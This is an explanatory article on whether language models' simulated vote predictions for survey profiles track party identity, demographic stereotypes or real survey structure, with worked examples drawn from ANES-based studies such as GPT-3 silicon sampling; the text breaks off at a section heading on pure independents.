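# Do language models' vote predictions follow party identity or demographic stereotypes, and how can the two be told apart?

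## How language models are asked to predict votes

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word in a text. In the early 2020s researchers began using these models to imitate survey respondents. They give the model a profile, which is a short description of a voter with details such as age, race, gender, ideology and party, and ask how that person would vote. When every profile comes from a real survey respondent, the set of answers is called a silicon sample.

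By 2026 the practice had spread well beyond a few political science departments. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tried a silicon sample as a pre-election poll for that year's US midterms in *Polling Without People*, and Karpas (2026) discussed simulated focus groups for campaigns in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force of American pollsters (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) described researchers who use synthetic answers to test questionnaires or fill gaps in real data, and vendors who sell "samples" with no human respondents.

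### One respondent, one prediction

Much of the evidence on US voters comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey that interviews a national sample of Americans around presidential elections. It records each respondent's background, party, opinions and reported vote (the vote they said they cast). A researcher can therefore withhold the reported vote, have a model predict it, and compare the prediction with the respondent's answer.

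Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, set the pattern with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. From the 2012 and 2016 surveys they took ten facts about each respondent: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discusses politics, feelings about the American flag, and state. (For 2020 they had to do without the flag and the state.) A template turned each fact into a first-person sentence and dropped the sentence if the answer was missing. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, later reused the 2016 version. Filled in for an invented respondent, it reads roughly like this:

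> Racially, I am white. I like to discuss politics with my family and friends ...

The text breaks off there on purpose. At that point GPT-3 assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. Argyle and colleagues did not have the model write anything; they read off these probabilities. Several tokens can stand for one candidate, so they added up "Trump", "trump", "Donald" and other variants, and also counted "Republican" and "conservative" towards Trump. They did the same for Clinton, ignored all other tokens, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. Suppose the Trump tokens get 0.42 in total, the Clinton tokens 0.18, and the remaining 0.40 goes to irrelevant words. The predicted vote probability for Trump is then

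0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.70.

Each respondent reports a single vote, so the researchers counted a probability above 0.50 as a predicted Republican vote and one below 0.50 as a predicted Democratic vote. If the woman from Ohio told the ANES that she voted for Trump, the prediction is a match. Across thousands of respondents, GPT-3's predictions matched most reported votes but were less accurate for people who lean toward neither party.

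The 0.50 cutoff is convenient but discards information. If 70 of 100 people with the same profile voted for Trump, the best a model can do is give each of them a 0.70 probability of having done so, yet the cutoff counts all 100 as Trump voters. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, describe the same problem when each prediction is decided by a majority of several runs. A change in a voter's probability has no effect until it crosses one half, and then it moves the group's total by a whole vote. Averaging the probabilities avoids this jump.

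Studies also differ in which people they include. Qi and colleagues left out everyone who abstained or chose a third party. Ahnert and colleagues kept non-voters and made "did not vote" a third possible answer. This makes the task harder, so the two studies' accuracy figures are not comparable.

The prompt has also changed since GPT-3, which was given a sentence to continue. Most newer models have been further trained to follow instructions, and researchers usually include instructions in the prompt. Ahnert and colleagues told their models to act as a political scientist predicting the person's answer, and for most of their methods they listed the permitted answers. The model is then forecasting someone else's answer, which is a slightly different task from finishing that person's own sentence.

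### Three readings of a vote probability

The method above reads the predicted vote probability from the model's probabilities for the next word. Researchers can also run the same prompt many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state a percentage. These three methods often give different numbers, which wouldn't happen if a model were just a store of probabilities.

Reading the next word requires access to the model's token probabilities. Researchers can see all of them with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) could get at most the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface, and used repeated sampling for GPT-5. Even with full access, a model built for conversation may open with "My answer is" and name the candidate afterwards. The probability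 of "Trump" as the first word then reflects how the model tends to phrase its answers as well as which candidate it would name. One remedy Ahnert and colleagues tested is to write those opening words into the answer and read the probabilities after them.

Repeated runs work with any model. The researcher sends the same profile K times and takes the share of runs that name, say, the Democrat:

p̂ = (number of runs naming the Democrat) / K.

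With K = 5, as in the tests by Qi and colleagues, this share can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. It also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours likelier words. At a temperature of 1 the program picks words in proportion to their probabilities, and at lower temperatures it picks the likeliest word more often than that. At 0.7, the value Qi and colleagues used, a candidate with a probability of 0.70 against a rival's 0.30 would be named in about 77% of runs. Actual answers can be far more lopsided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the same candidate in all five runs for over 99% of respondents.

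To get a stated percentage, the researcher asks the model to write a probability for each candidate, such as 70% for Trump and 30% for Clinton. This requires no sampling, and the number can take any value.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) shows that different ways of getting a probability from a model can give very different results. In a toy experiment, the prompt gave the odds of a biased coin and asked for a flip. The model's next-token probability of heads was far from the odds given in the prompt. The results were close to those odds when the model stated them or wrote a string of 30 flips in one answer.

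The same team then asked models for the spread of opinion within groups such as Democrats or women, on survey questions and on books. They measured the error by total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match with the human answers and 1 is a complete mismatch. GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.229 and its next-token probabilities scored 0.550, which is worse than the 0.363 from spreading the probability evenly over all the answers. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) still found a difference between single answers and stated percentages when it tested travel destinations. Repeated single choices clustered on very few places, while one stated distribution covered 34 or 35.

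According to Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, a model trained only to predict text should give each answer a probability that matches how often it appears in the text. Further training to give good answers instead rewards the best single answer, which for a profile that splits 70 to 30 is always the majority candidate. A next-token probability near 1 may then reflect which answer is best more than how many such people voted that way. Wagner and Abend therefore argue for having the model state the probability.

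The evidence for using stated percentages to predict US votes is weaker than the coin test suggests. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods on four surveys, using 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models. Stated percentages matched the human groups best on average across the surveys. On the 2016 ANES, however, their advantage over plain next-token probabilities was only 0.028 in total variation distance, too small to distinguish from zero. In two German elections, the advantage was 0.22 and 0.30. Forcing the model to pick one answer from a fixed list matched individual Americans best.

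The plain next-token reading was also sensitive to how the options were presented. The researchers reversed the order of the options and replaced names with letters, then measured how often the predictions stayed the same, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Among the largest models, the next-token reading scored 0.27 across the four surveys, compared with 0.60 for stated percentages and 0.74 for the forced choice.

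A lopsided prediction is hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher obtained it. A model that picks the Republican in five runs out of five might write "60%" if asked for the chance of a Republican vote. A test for stereotypes that obtains predictions in only one way may therefore partly measure the effect of that method.

### From single profiles to an electorate

A poll needs a total, and a model's training text is a poor guide to who the voters are. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate. Argyle and colleagues therefore take only half of the calculation from the model and the other half from a survey. They call this silicon sampling. With V for the vote and B for the profile (their word is "backstory"), it comes to

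P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all profiles B.

P(B), the frequency of each kind of person, comes from the ANES. The model provides P(V | B), the probability that such a person votes for a given candidate. In practice, the researcher runs the model once per respondent and averages the predicted vote probabilities, using survey weights if the sample requires weighting.

The survey corrects only P(B). If the model is wrong about how a certain kind of person votes, the error will affect the result even when the set of profiles is perfectly representative. Errors for different groups can also cancel, which hides them. Suppose 60% of an electorate has profile A and votes Republican 30% of the time, and 40% has profile B and votes Republican 80% of the time. The Republican total is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.50. A model that puts the two figures at 20% and 95% also arrives at 0.50, even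 though it is wrong about both groups and exaggerates the difference between them. A correct total is therefore poor evidence that P(V | B) is right for each kind of person, which the method requires.

To predict votes, a model needs what Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model mirror those in human groups. They set out four criteria. First, readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. Second, readers should be able to infer the profile from the answer. Third, the answer should follow naturally from the prompt. Fourth, the links between background, ideas and behaviour in the model's answers should match those found in human data. This last criterion, which they call pattern correspondence, matters most for vote prediction. They set no numerical threshold for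 any of the four, and they do not claim that a model can simulate a particular individual.

### The party scale

Party identification contributes far more to the prediction than most other items in the profile. It is a person's own statement of attachment to a party, distinct from formal membership or voter registration. ANES interviewers first ask people whether they think of themselves as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. They then ask those who name a party whether they are strong or not very strong supporters, and ask independents whether they feel closer to either party. The answers form a seven-point scale: strong Democrat, not very strong Democrat, independent closer to the Democrats, independent, independent closer to the Republicans, not very strong Republican, strong Republican.

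The independents next to the midpoint are leaners, and most of them vote for the party they lean toward. Only those at the midpoint are pure independents. Argyle and colleagues cite research that finds this group the most conflicted about the two parties, the least interested in and informed about politics, and the least likely to vote. A profile that includes "independent" therefore gives a person or a model little basis for predicting the vote.

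Party identification is usually thought to be strongly linked to the vote because it is a lasting attachment, often formed early in life, that influences how people judge each new candidate. The American system strengthens the link because only two presidential candidates normally have a chance, each carries a party label, and the parties are now so far apart that few people find both acceptable. Some of the influence probably runs the other way, since people who come to prefer a party's candidates may start to call themselves its supporters. The direction hardly matters for prediction. When Argyle and colleagues removed items from their profiles, party predicted the vote better than ideology did, though no single item accounted for all of the accuracy.

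Even people with the strongest party label sometimes vote for the other party's candidate. The hardest cases that Ahnert and colleagues found in the 2016 ANES include a strong Democrat in California who reported voting for Trump and an extremely conservative strong Republican in Texas who reported voting for Clinton. No model could be expected to identify these two voters from their profiles, but a good model can put the probability that people like them vote for their own party slightly below certainty, in line with how rare such exceptions are.

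Some studies include party in the profile, but Qi and colleagues leave it out and give their models race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. When a prompt includes "strong Republican", a model can correctly predict the votes of nearly everyone with that label from the label alone. Without party in the prompt, the prediction has to come from ideology and demographic traits, so any excess weight on the demographic traits is more likely to show in the predictions.

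## What separates survey structure from a stereotype

We can learn little about how a model predicts votes from the fact that it correctly predicts a strong Republican's vote. The model may have learned from its training text the same patterns that surveys record, or it may rely on the party label alone. To distinguish between such explanations, researchers need cases where each would produce a different prediction.

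### Four explanations

Survey structure is the way vote choice varies with party, race and other traits, alone and in combination, in good survey data. Political scientists often summarise it with a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each trait:

log-odds of a Republican vote = constant + party weight + race weight + ideology weight + …

The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at p = 0.50 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Extra terms can let the effect of race depend on party. A researcher can fit this regression once to the respondents' reported votes and again to the model's predictions for the same people, and then compare the weights. Four explanations are worth separating:

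- Survey structure: the two sets of weights match. Changing the race in a profile moves the prediction about as far as the survey says it should.
- Demographic stereotype: the model's weights on race, gender or age are larger than the survey's.
- Partisan stereotype: the party label settles the prediction, and the other traits hardly matter among people who share it.
- Guessed party: the profile gives no party, so the model infers one from the demographic traits and predicts the vote that goes with it.

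| Explanation | Same party, different race | Same party, different ideology | No party in the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey structure | Difference as in the survey | Difference as in the survey | Probabilities as in the survey, often close to the middle |
| Demographic stereotype | Difference too large | Roughly as in the survey | Differences between races too large |
| Partisan stereotype | Almost no difference | Almost no difference | No clear prediction |
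| Guessed party | Difference as in the survey | Difference as in the survey | Probabilities too close to 0 or 1 |

A model can also combine these. It might treat party as decisive for partisans and rely too much on race for pure independents.

The regressions on the model's predictions and on the survey responses have to include the same items. Race is correlated with party, so its weight in the survey regression increases when party is left out. Race should therefore also matter more in the predictions that Qi and colleagues collect without party. A large effect of race in those predictions is evidence of a stereotype only if it exceeds the effect in the survey for the same items.

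Inferring a missing party isn't a mistake in itself. By the rules of probability,

P(vote | profile) = Σ P(vote | profile, party) · P(party | profile), summed over the parties.

A forecaster who doesn't know a person's party should average the vote probabilities for each party, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to it. Suppose 55% of the people with some profile are Republicans, 45% are Democrats, and 95% of each group vote for their own party. The correct probability of a Republican vote is 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.545. A model that treats the person as definitely Republican wrongly predicts 0.95.

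Some evidence suggests that models infer politics from demographic cues when given little other information. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Demographic Biases in Political Ideology Attribution by Vision-Language Models*, showed GPT-4o mini a series of campaign adverts that differed only in the candidate's computer-generated face. The text had no political content. The model had to choose one of five labels from "very conservative" to "very liberal". It chose one of the two liberal labels in 59% of responses for Black candidates and 30% for white ones, and in 58% for women and 31% for men. In 3,919 responses about Black candidates, it never chose a conservative label. Because the test concerns candidates' ideology, it supports only the first half of the guessed-party explanation and doesn't show that the model then predicts a matching vote.

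### Why a partisan stereotype can look like success

In an invented group of 1,000 Republicans, 900 are conservatives, 97% of whom vote Republican, and 100 are moderates, 80% of whom do. A model that reproduces survey structure assigns the conservatives a 0.97 probability of voting Republican and the moderates 0.80. A model with a partisan stereotype assigns everyone a probability of 1. With the usual cutoff of 0.50, both models classify all 1,000 people as Republican voters, and both are right about 953 of them.

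The vote total doesn't distinguish the two models either. If the electorate also contains 1,000 Democrats who mirror these Republicans, both models predict a Republican share of exactly 50%.

Scoring the probabilities helps a little. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a Republican vote and the outcome (1 for a Republican vote, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. It is 0.042 for survey structure and 0.047 for the stereotype, a difference a researcher could easily miss. Among the moderates, though, one model predicts 20 defectors and the other predicts none.

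Both explanations therefore predict high accuracy among partisans. But a model that tracks partisan identity should also give strong Republicans, "not very strong" Republicans and leaners the different probabilities that the survey shows for them. Within each of these categories, its predictions should vary with ideology and race as much as real voters' choices do. A campaign that wants to know which Republicans might defect needs this information, and a partisan stereotype can't supply it because it only sorts people into two camps.

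### How a stereotype can contain some truth

Many psychologists think stereotypes exaggerate real differences between groups, whereas in everyday use the word often simply means a false belief about a group. The psychologists call their view the "kernel of truth" hypothesis, and *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) turns it into a mathematical model.

One account of stereotypes starts from the representativeness heuristic, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group, even if it is rare in both. For example, only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, but that share is higher than in the rest of the country. Old age therefore comes to mind first when many people think of Florida, and they overestimate how many of its residents are elderly.

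In one version of the model, the believed share of a trait t in group G is proportional to

P(t | G) × [P(t | G) / P(t | −G)]^θ,

where −G is the comparison group and θ measures how strongly representativeness distorts the belief. At θ = 0 the belief is accurate. A two-party vote has only two "traits", voting Democratic and voting Republican. Let p be the true Democratic share in the group and q the true share in the comparison group. Dividing the believed Democratic share by the believed Republican share and taking logarithms gives

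believed log-odds = logit(p) + θ(logit(p) − logit(q)).

Suppose 48% of men and 54% of women vote Democratic, and θ = 1. The log-odds are −0.080 for men and 0.160 for women, a difference of 0.240. The believed log-odds for men are −0.080 − 0.240 = −0.320, which corresponds to a Democratic share of about 42%. For women they are 0.160 + 0.240 = 0.400, or a share of about 60%. The believed gap is therefore about 18 points, compared with a real gap of 6.

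Women do vote more Democratic than men, but the belief exaggerates the gap. A test that checks only the direction of a model's group differences would therefore not detect this kind of stereotype. The test also has to measure the size of the gap. Gap amplification does this by dividing the model's gap by the survey's, which gives about 3 in this example.

The formula also gives a way to estimate θ from a model's predictions. Whatever the true shares, the gap in log-odds grows by a factor of 1 + 2θ, so

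θ = ½ × (model's gap in log-odds / survey's gap in log-odds − 1).

If the model leans toward one party and this shifts both groups' log-odds equally, the shift cancels out in the calculation. A negative θ means the model makes the groups more alike than they are.

Measuring the gap in percentage points can understate the distortion when the groups are already far apart. Suppose 95% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans vote Democratic. With θ = 1, the same value as for men and women, the believed shares are almost exactly 100% and 0%. The gap grows from 90 points to almost 100, so the gap amplification is only 1.1. The same degree of exaggeration can therefore produce a low gap amplification for party and a high one for gender.

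The theory also predicts that beliefs about a group depend on which group it is compared with. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by showing 301 people a group of 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, beside 25 cartoon boys. When the boys wore the same mix of colours, 35% of participants named the rarer colour as the most common. When the boys wore blue instead of green, so that only girls wore green, 46% made this mistake.

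This makes the formula harder to apply to a voter profile, which doesn't include a comparison group. Suppose 60% of Hispanic voters, 42% of white voters and 88% of Black voters choose the Democrat. With θ = 1, the believed Democratic share among Hispanic voters is 76% if they are compared with white voters and 23% if they are compared with Black voters. Bordalo and colleagues suggest using the rest of the population as the comparison group when the question doesn't imply one.

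They also found exaggeration in real political beliefs, using 45 questions about morality and ten policy questions that the ANES had asked in several years. In 109 of 111 comparisons, people thought the two political sides were further apart than they were, by an average of 0.62 of a scale position. Outside politics, many of the studies they cite found roughly accurate beliefs about race and gender, so there is no reason to assume that a model will exaggerate every kind of group difference.

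### How models place the two parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, used this framework to test six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. They took ten issues from the ANES, nine of them on a seven-point scale, and asked each model 20 times where it would place the Democratic Party and the Republican Party. They compared the answers with where each party's supporters placed themselves and where survey respondents placed the parties.

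On health insurance, 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' own positions | 3.10 | 4.90 | 1.80 |
| Where people placed the parties | 2.88 | 5.13 | 2.25 |
| Where GPT-3.5 placed the parties | 2.30 | 6.90 | 4.60 |

To summarise the exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues used a version of the theory for averages:

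predicted Republican average = (1 + γ) × true Republican average − γ × true Democratic average.

γ is the overshoot divided by the true gap. On health insurance, GPT-3.5 placed Republicans 2.0 points too far to the right, and the true gap is 1.8, so γ is 1.11. The average γ across the issues was 0.44 for people and higher for every model: 0.59 for Llama 3 8B, 0.76 for Qwen2.5 72B, 0.86 for Llama 2 70B, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

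These averages are rough because γ becomes unstable when the true gap is small. Republicans and Democrats differed by only 0.27 points on women's rights, and the human γ there was 3.26. Excluding that issue lowers the human average to about 0.13 and raises GPT-4's to about 1.0, which strengthens the finding that GPT-4 exaggerates more than people do.

A party's position may also differ from the average position of its supporters. Someone who places "the Republican Party" at 6 may be thinking of its members of Congress. This could inflate γ for both people and models, so comparing their values is more informative than looking at either alone. The models are also several generations old.

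Jeoung and colleagues' results fit a partisan stereotype best, since the models portrayed the typical Republican as more right-wing than real Republicans are. The study did not have the models predict votes, but if the same exaggeration carries over to votes, predictions will underestimate how many people defect from their party. The size of the exaggeration also depends on the prompt. A warning about the representativeness heuristic, placed before the question, reduced another measure of exaggeration on these issues in five of the six models.

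### What people get wrong about the parties

Models learn from what people write, so some of their errors about the parties may come from people's errors. In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belong to groups commonly associated with that party. Ahler and Sood took the actual shares from large 2012 surveys.

| Group | Average estimate | Actual share |
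|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are Black | 41.9% | 23.9% |
| Democrats who belong to a union | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 28.7% | 8.7% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 41.6% | 34.3% |
| Republicans who live in the South | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Republicans aged 65 or older | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 | 38.2% | 2.2% |

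People overestimated all eight groups. They were worse at judging the opposing party, but they were wrong about their own as well.

These figures describe the makeup of a party, while a vote prediction usually infers a person's party from their group. An error in one can carry over to the other. Suppose the parties are equally large, and 10.5% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans are union members (the Republican figure is invented). Among union members who support either party, 10.5 / (10.5 + 7) = 60% are Democrats. Using the believed figure of 39.3% instead of 10.5% raises that share to 85%. A model that learned this belief would give union membership far too much weight.

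For seven of the eight groups, the people who followed political news most closely had the most distorted estimates. They probably write much of the political text on the internet, which would make their errors especially common in training data. Ahler and Sood studied only people, so this is a conjecture about models. Training text also includes election results, exit polls and published survey tables, which could move a model's estimates closer to the true figures.

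### Is every prediction from group data a stereotype?

One could object that there is no real difference between survey structure and a stereotype. A model given only a person's race, age and party has to predict that person's vote from how similar people voted, and so does a regression fitted to a survey. Some economists use the word "stereotype" for this kind of inference. In the theory of statistical discrimination, as Bordalo and colleagues describe it, a stereotype is a rational belief about one person based on correct information about the group.

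If "stereotype" covers every prediction that uses group data, the word no longer separates good forecasts from bad ones. Researchers can measure a demographic stereotype if they define it as more weight on a label than the survey data justify. This definition also avoids implying that a model should give every group the same predictions, which would be the remedy if any use of group data were a fault. Qi and colleagues point out that similar treatment across groups is a sensible aim in hiring, but groups vote differently, so equal predictions could make the errors larger.

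Giving two people with identical profiles the same probability isn't a fault either. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women who eat 800 and 2,200 calories a day. A model can still correctly predict how often people with a given profile vote for each candidate.

This property is called calibration. Among people to whom a calibrated model gives a 0.70 chance of voting Republican, about 70% did so. Researchers need to check calibration within groups as well as overall. In the example of men and women, the believed shares of 42% and 60% and the true shares of 48% and 54% both average 51%, so only a separate check for each gender would reveal the exaggerated gap.

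Calibration is still a weak test, because a model could pass it by giving every man 0.48 and every woman 0.54, ignoring party and everything else in their profiles. The predictions also need the right spread within each group. Men with different parties and ideologies should get different probabilities, and if voters with the same profile split 70 to 30, the model's repeated answers for that profile should split in about that proportion.

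Models often understate how much respondents vary. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated samples varied too little and turned groups into caricatures. In *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024), Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick told a model it was a random member of a group, such as rural Christians in Pennsylvania, and explicitly not the average member. When asked to choose between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, the model gave nearly all the probability to the candidate the group's majority was expected to prefer.

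The same researchers also asked directly for each candidate's 2020 vote share in every state, and the answers were off by less than half a percentage point on average. Those results were in the training text, so the answers didn't require forecasting. But their accuracy suggests that a model can give the correct share when asked for it and still give a lopsided answer when it plays a single voter.

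*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) proposes a measure that captures exaggerated gaps and missing spread together. It compares how much of the variation in answers a group label explains among real people with how much it explains in the model's answers. In the example of men and women, with equal numbers of each, gender explains about 0.4% of the variation in real votes and about 3.2% in believed votes. Tripling the gap multiplies the explained share by roughly nine, so ratios on this measure look more dramatic than ratios of gaps.

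Chen and colleagues treat political views as a group label alongside race and gender. In one of their most extreme results, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to roughly 67% in a model's answers. Because the label is political, this result resembles a partisan stereotype more than a demographic one.

All of these comparisons use the survey as the standard, but survey estimates for small groups are uncertain. If a survey includes 100 people of a given race and party, and 80 of them voted Republican, sampling error alone means the true share could be from about 72% to 88%. A model's prediction of 73% for this group could therefore reflect a racial stereotype or be accurate.

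## Matching predictions to real voters: partisans and independents

A partisan stereotype should be easiest to detect among people weakly attached to a party, since more of them vote against their party. Argyle and colleagues reported GPT-3's results separately for strong partisans, weak partisans (those who gave the ANES answer "not very strong"), leaners and pure independents, which allows a first check. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model could have learned the results of the 2012 and 2016 elections but not the 2020 one.

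GPT-3's overall predictions were fairly close to how the respondents voted. Its average probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 in 2012, compared with an actual Republican share of 0.404 among the respondents. The figures were 0.432 and 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 in 2020. The predictions were slightly too Democratic in the first two elections and six points too Republican in the third, so the errors did not consistently favor one party.

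### How often GPT-3 matched the reported vote

After cutting the probabilities at 0.50, Argyle and colleagues counted how many predictions matched the reported vote:

| Group | Agreement 2012 | Agreement 2016 | Agreement 2020 | Tetrachoric correlation 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Strong partisans | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Weak partisans | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
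| Leaners | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Pure independents | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

Agreement flatters a model when almost everyone in a group votes the same way. GPT-3 matched 95% of liberals in 2016, but a forecaster who guessed "Clinton" for every liberal would have done about as well. The supplement by Argyle and colleagues therefore also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

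κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement that would remain if someone shuffled the model's predictions among the group's members. In 2016, κ was 0.25 for liberals, 0.46 for weak partisans, 0.74 for leaners and 0.95 for strong partisans. κ was high for strong partisans because that group contains both Democrats and Republicans, and shuffling would make many predictions wrong.

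The tetrachoric correlation in the last column takes another route. It assumes that behind each yes-or-no vote lies a continuous leaning, spread across people in a bell curve, and that a person votes Republican when the leaning passes some threshold. It makes the same assumption about the model's predictions. The tetrachoric correlation ρ is the correlation between these two hidden leanings that best accounts for the observed matches and mismatches. At 0 the prediction gives no information about the vote, and at 1 it gives complete information. If half of the voters and half of the predictions are Republican,

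agreement = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π.

The 2020 correlation of 0.94 for the whole sample gives an agreement of 0.89, the same figure Argyle and colleagues found. The correlation of 1.00 for strong partisans is rounded, since an agreement of 0.97 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.996. The correlation of 0.02 for pure independents in 2020 corresponds to an agreement of 0.51, so knowing GPT-3's prediction was almost no help in guessing their votes. The correlation for this group had been 0.31 in 2012 and 0.41 in 2016.

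### A rule that needs no model

A forecaster could get most of these matches without a language model by assuming that everyone votes for the party they name or lean toward. How well this party rule works depends on how loyal each kind of partisan is.

ICPSR's *example of a contingency table*, a teaching page from a large archive of social science data, breaks down about 6,000 votes from 2020 by position on the seven-point party scale. Among strong Democrats, 1,500 voted for Biden and 31 for Trump. Among strong Republicans, 1,260 voted for Trump and 48 for Biden. Leaving out third-party votes, as Argyle and colleagues did, the rule is right about

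(1,500 + 1,260) / (1,531 + 1,308) = 97.2%

of strong partisans. The same calculation gives 86.5% for weak partisans and 90.1% for leaners. Pure independents have no party, so the rule has to toss a coin for them.

| Group | GPT-3, 2020 | Party rule, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Weak partisans | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Leaners | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Pure independents | 0.53 | 0.50 |
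| Whole sample | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The two columns may not cover exactly the same people, but the samples look very similar. Trump has 42.0% of the two-party vote in ICPSR's table and 41.2% among Argyle and colleagues' respondents. Averaging GPT-3's results for the four groups, weighted by the group sizes in ICPSR's table, also gives GPT-3's overall result of 0.89.

The party rule alone could account for all of GPT-3's agreement in 2020. A forecaster who knew only a voter's party would have done at least as well as GPT-3 did with eight items from the profile. In the supplement, a free model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) came close to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This fits the same explanation, because a small model can also use the party label if that label carries most of the information.

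It doesn't follow that GPT-3 was applying the rule. Let L be the share of a group that voted for its own party, d the share that the model expects to defect, and r the fraction of those expected defectors who really did. Compared with the rule, the model loses the loyal voters it marks as defectors and gains the real defectors it finds:

agreement = L − d(1 − r) + d·r = L − d(1 − 2r).

For weak partisans in 2020, L is 0.865 and the agreement is 0.82, so d(1 − 2r) is about 0.045. GPT-3 must therefore have predicted that at least 4.5% of weak partisans would defect, and fewer than half of those people can have actually defected. If a quarter of them did, GPT-3 predicted defection for 9% of weak partisans. GPT-3 therefore didn't always follow the party label, and it would have matched more votes if it had.

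GPT-3's departures from the rule are evidence against a strict partisan stereotype, but they are poor evidence for survey structure because they were wrong more often than right. Among strong partisans, GPT-3 scored the same as the rule, as both explanations predict.

GPT-3's probabilities are more informative than its yes-or-no votes. Argyle and colleagues published six profiles from 2016 with the model's predictions. GPT-3 gave a strong Republican in Louisiana a 96% chance of voting for Trump, a weak Republican in Arkansas 77%, and a moderate in Texas who leaned Republican 75%. According to the polling firm YouGov, 94% of strong Republicans, 84% of weak ones and 85% of Republican leaners voted for Trump that year, with third-party votes included in the total. GPT-3's probabilities also fall from the strong Republican to the other two, but somewhat more steeply than the real vote shares.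 Single profiles prove little, since these three men differ in other ways too, but a model with a strict partisan stereotype would have put all three close to 100%.

Argyle and colleagues also tested how well GPT-3 reproduced the associations between survey answers. They gave it a 2016 respondent's answers to all but one of a set of questions, phrased as an interview, and had it supply the missing answer. They then measured the association between each pair of items with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The average difference between GPT-3's values and the human ones was 0.026 in magnitude, which is small, but positive and negative differences can cancel in such an average. Comparing pairs of items also doesn't control for party. Church attendance and vote can show the right association simply because both are associated with party, so a model that relied almost entirely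 on party could pass this test.

### Why leaners are easier to predict than weak partisans

GPT-3 did better on people who call themselves independents than on people who name a party, partly because independents who lean toward a party were more loyal to it than weak partisans were. In ICPSR's table of voters who chose a major candidate, 96.9% of Democratic leaners voted for Biden, compared with 93.1% of weak Democrats, and 81.1% of Republican leaners voted for Trump, compared with 79.1% of weak Republicans. YouGov's 2020 figures also show more loyalty among Republican leaners (93%) than among weak Republicans (87%).

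The pattern also appeared in 2016. Old North State Politics (2018), a blog on North Carolina politics, found in that year's ANES that 81% of Democratic leaners and 80% of Republican leaners voted for the party they leaned toward, a higher rate than among weak partisans. These percentages include third-party voters in the total, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-3's 0.87 for leaners in 2016. If 10% of leaners chose a third party, for example, 80% loyalty among all leaners would become 89% among those who chose a major-party candidate.

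One plausible reason is that the survey identifies leaners by asking independents which party they feel closer to, and they may answer with the candidate they already plan to vote for in mind. A weak Democrat may instead be reporting an old family attachment that no longer decides their vote.

But leaners' greater loyalty explains only part of the gap in GPT-3's agreement. In 2020, leaners were 3.6 points more loyal than weak partisans, while GPT-3's agreement was 7 points higher for leaners. The rest of the gap comes from GPT-3's wrong guesses about which weak partisans would defect.

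The wording of the profiles may have contributed. In Argyle and colleagues' examples, the ANES answer "not very strong Republican" became "weak Republican", while a leaner became "an independent who leans Republican". A model trained on ordinary prose could treat "weak" as a sign of doubt and "leans Republican" as a sign of how the person will vote. Ideology may also have contributed, since the model could predict a defection when a weak partisan's ideology points the other way. Researchers could separate the effects of wording and ideology by changing only the words that describe party identity in each profile.

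### Are pure independents unpredictable?

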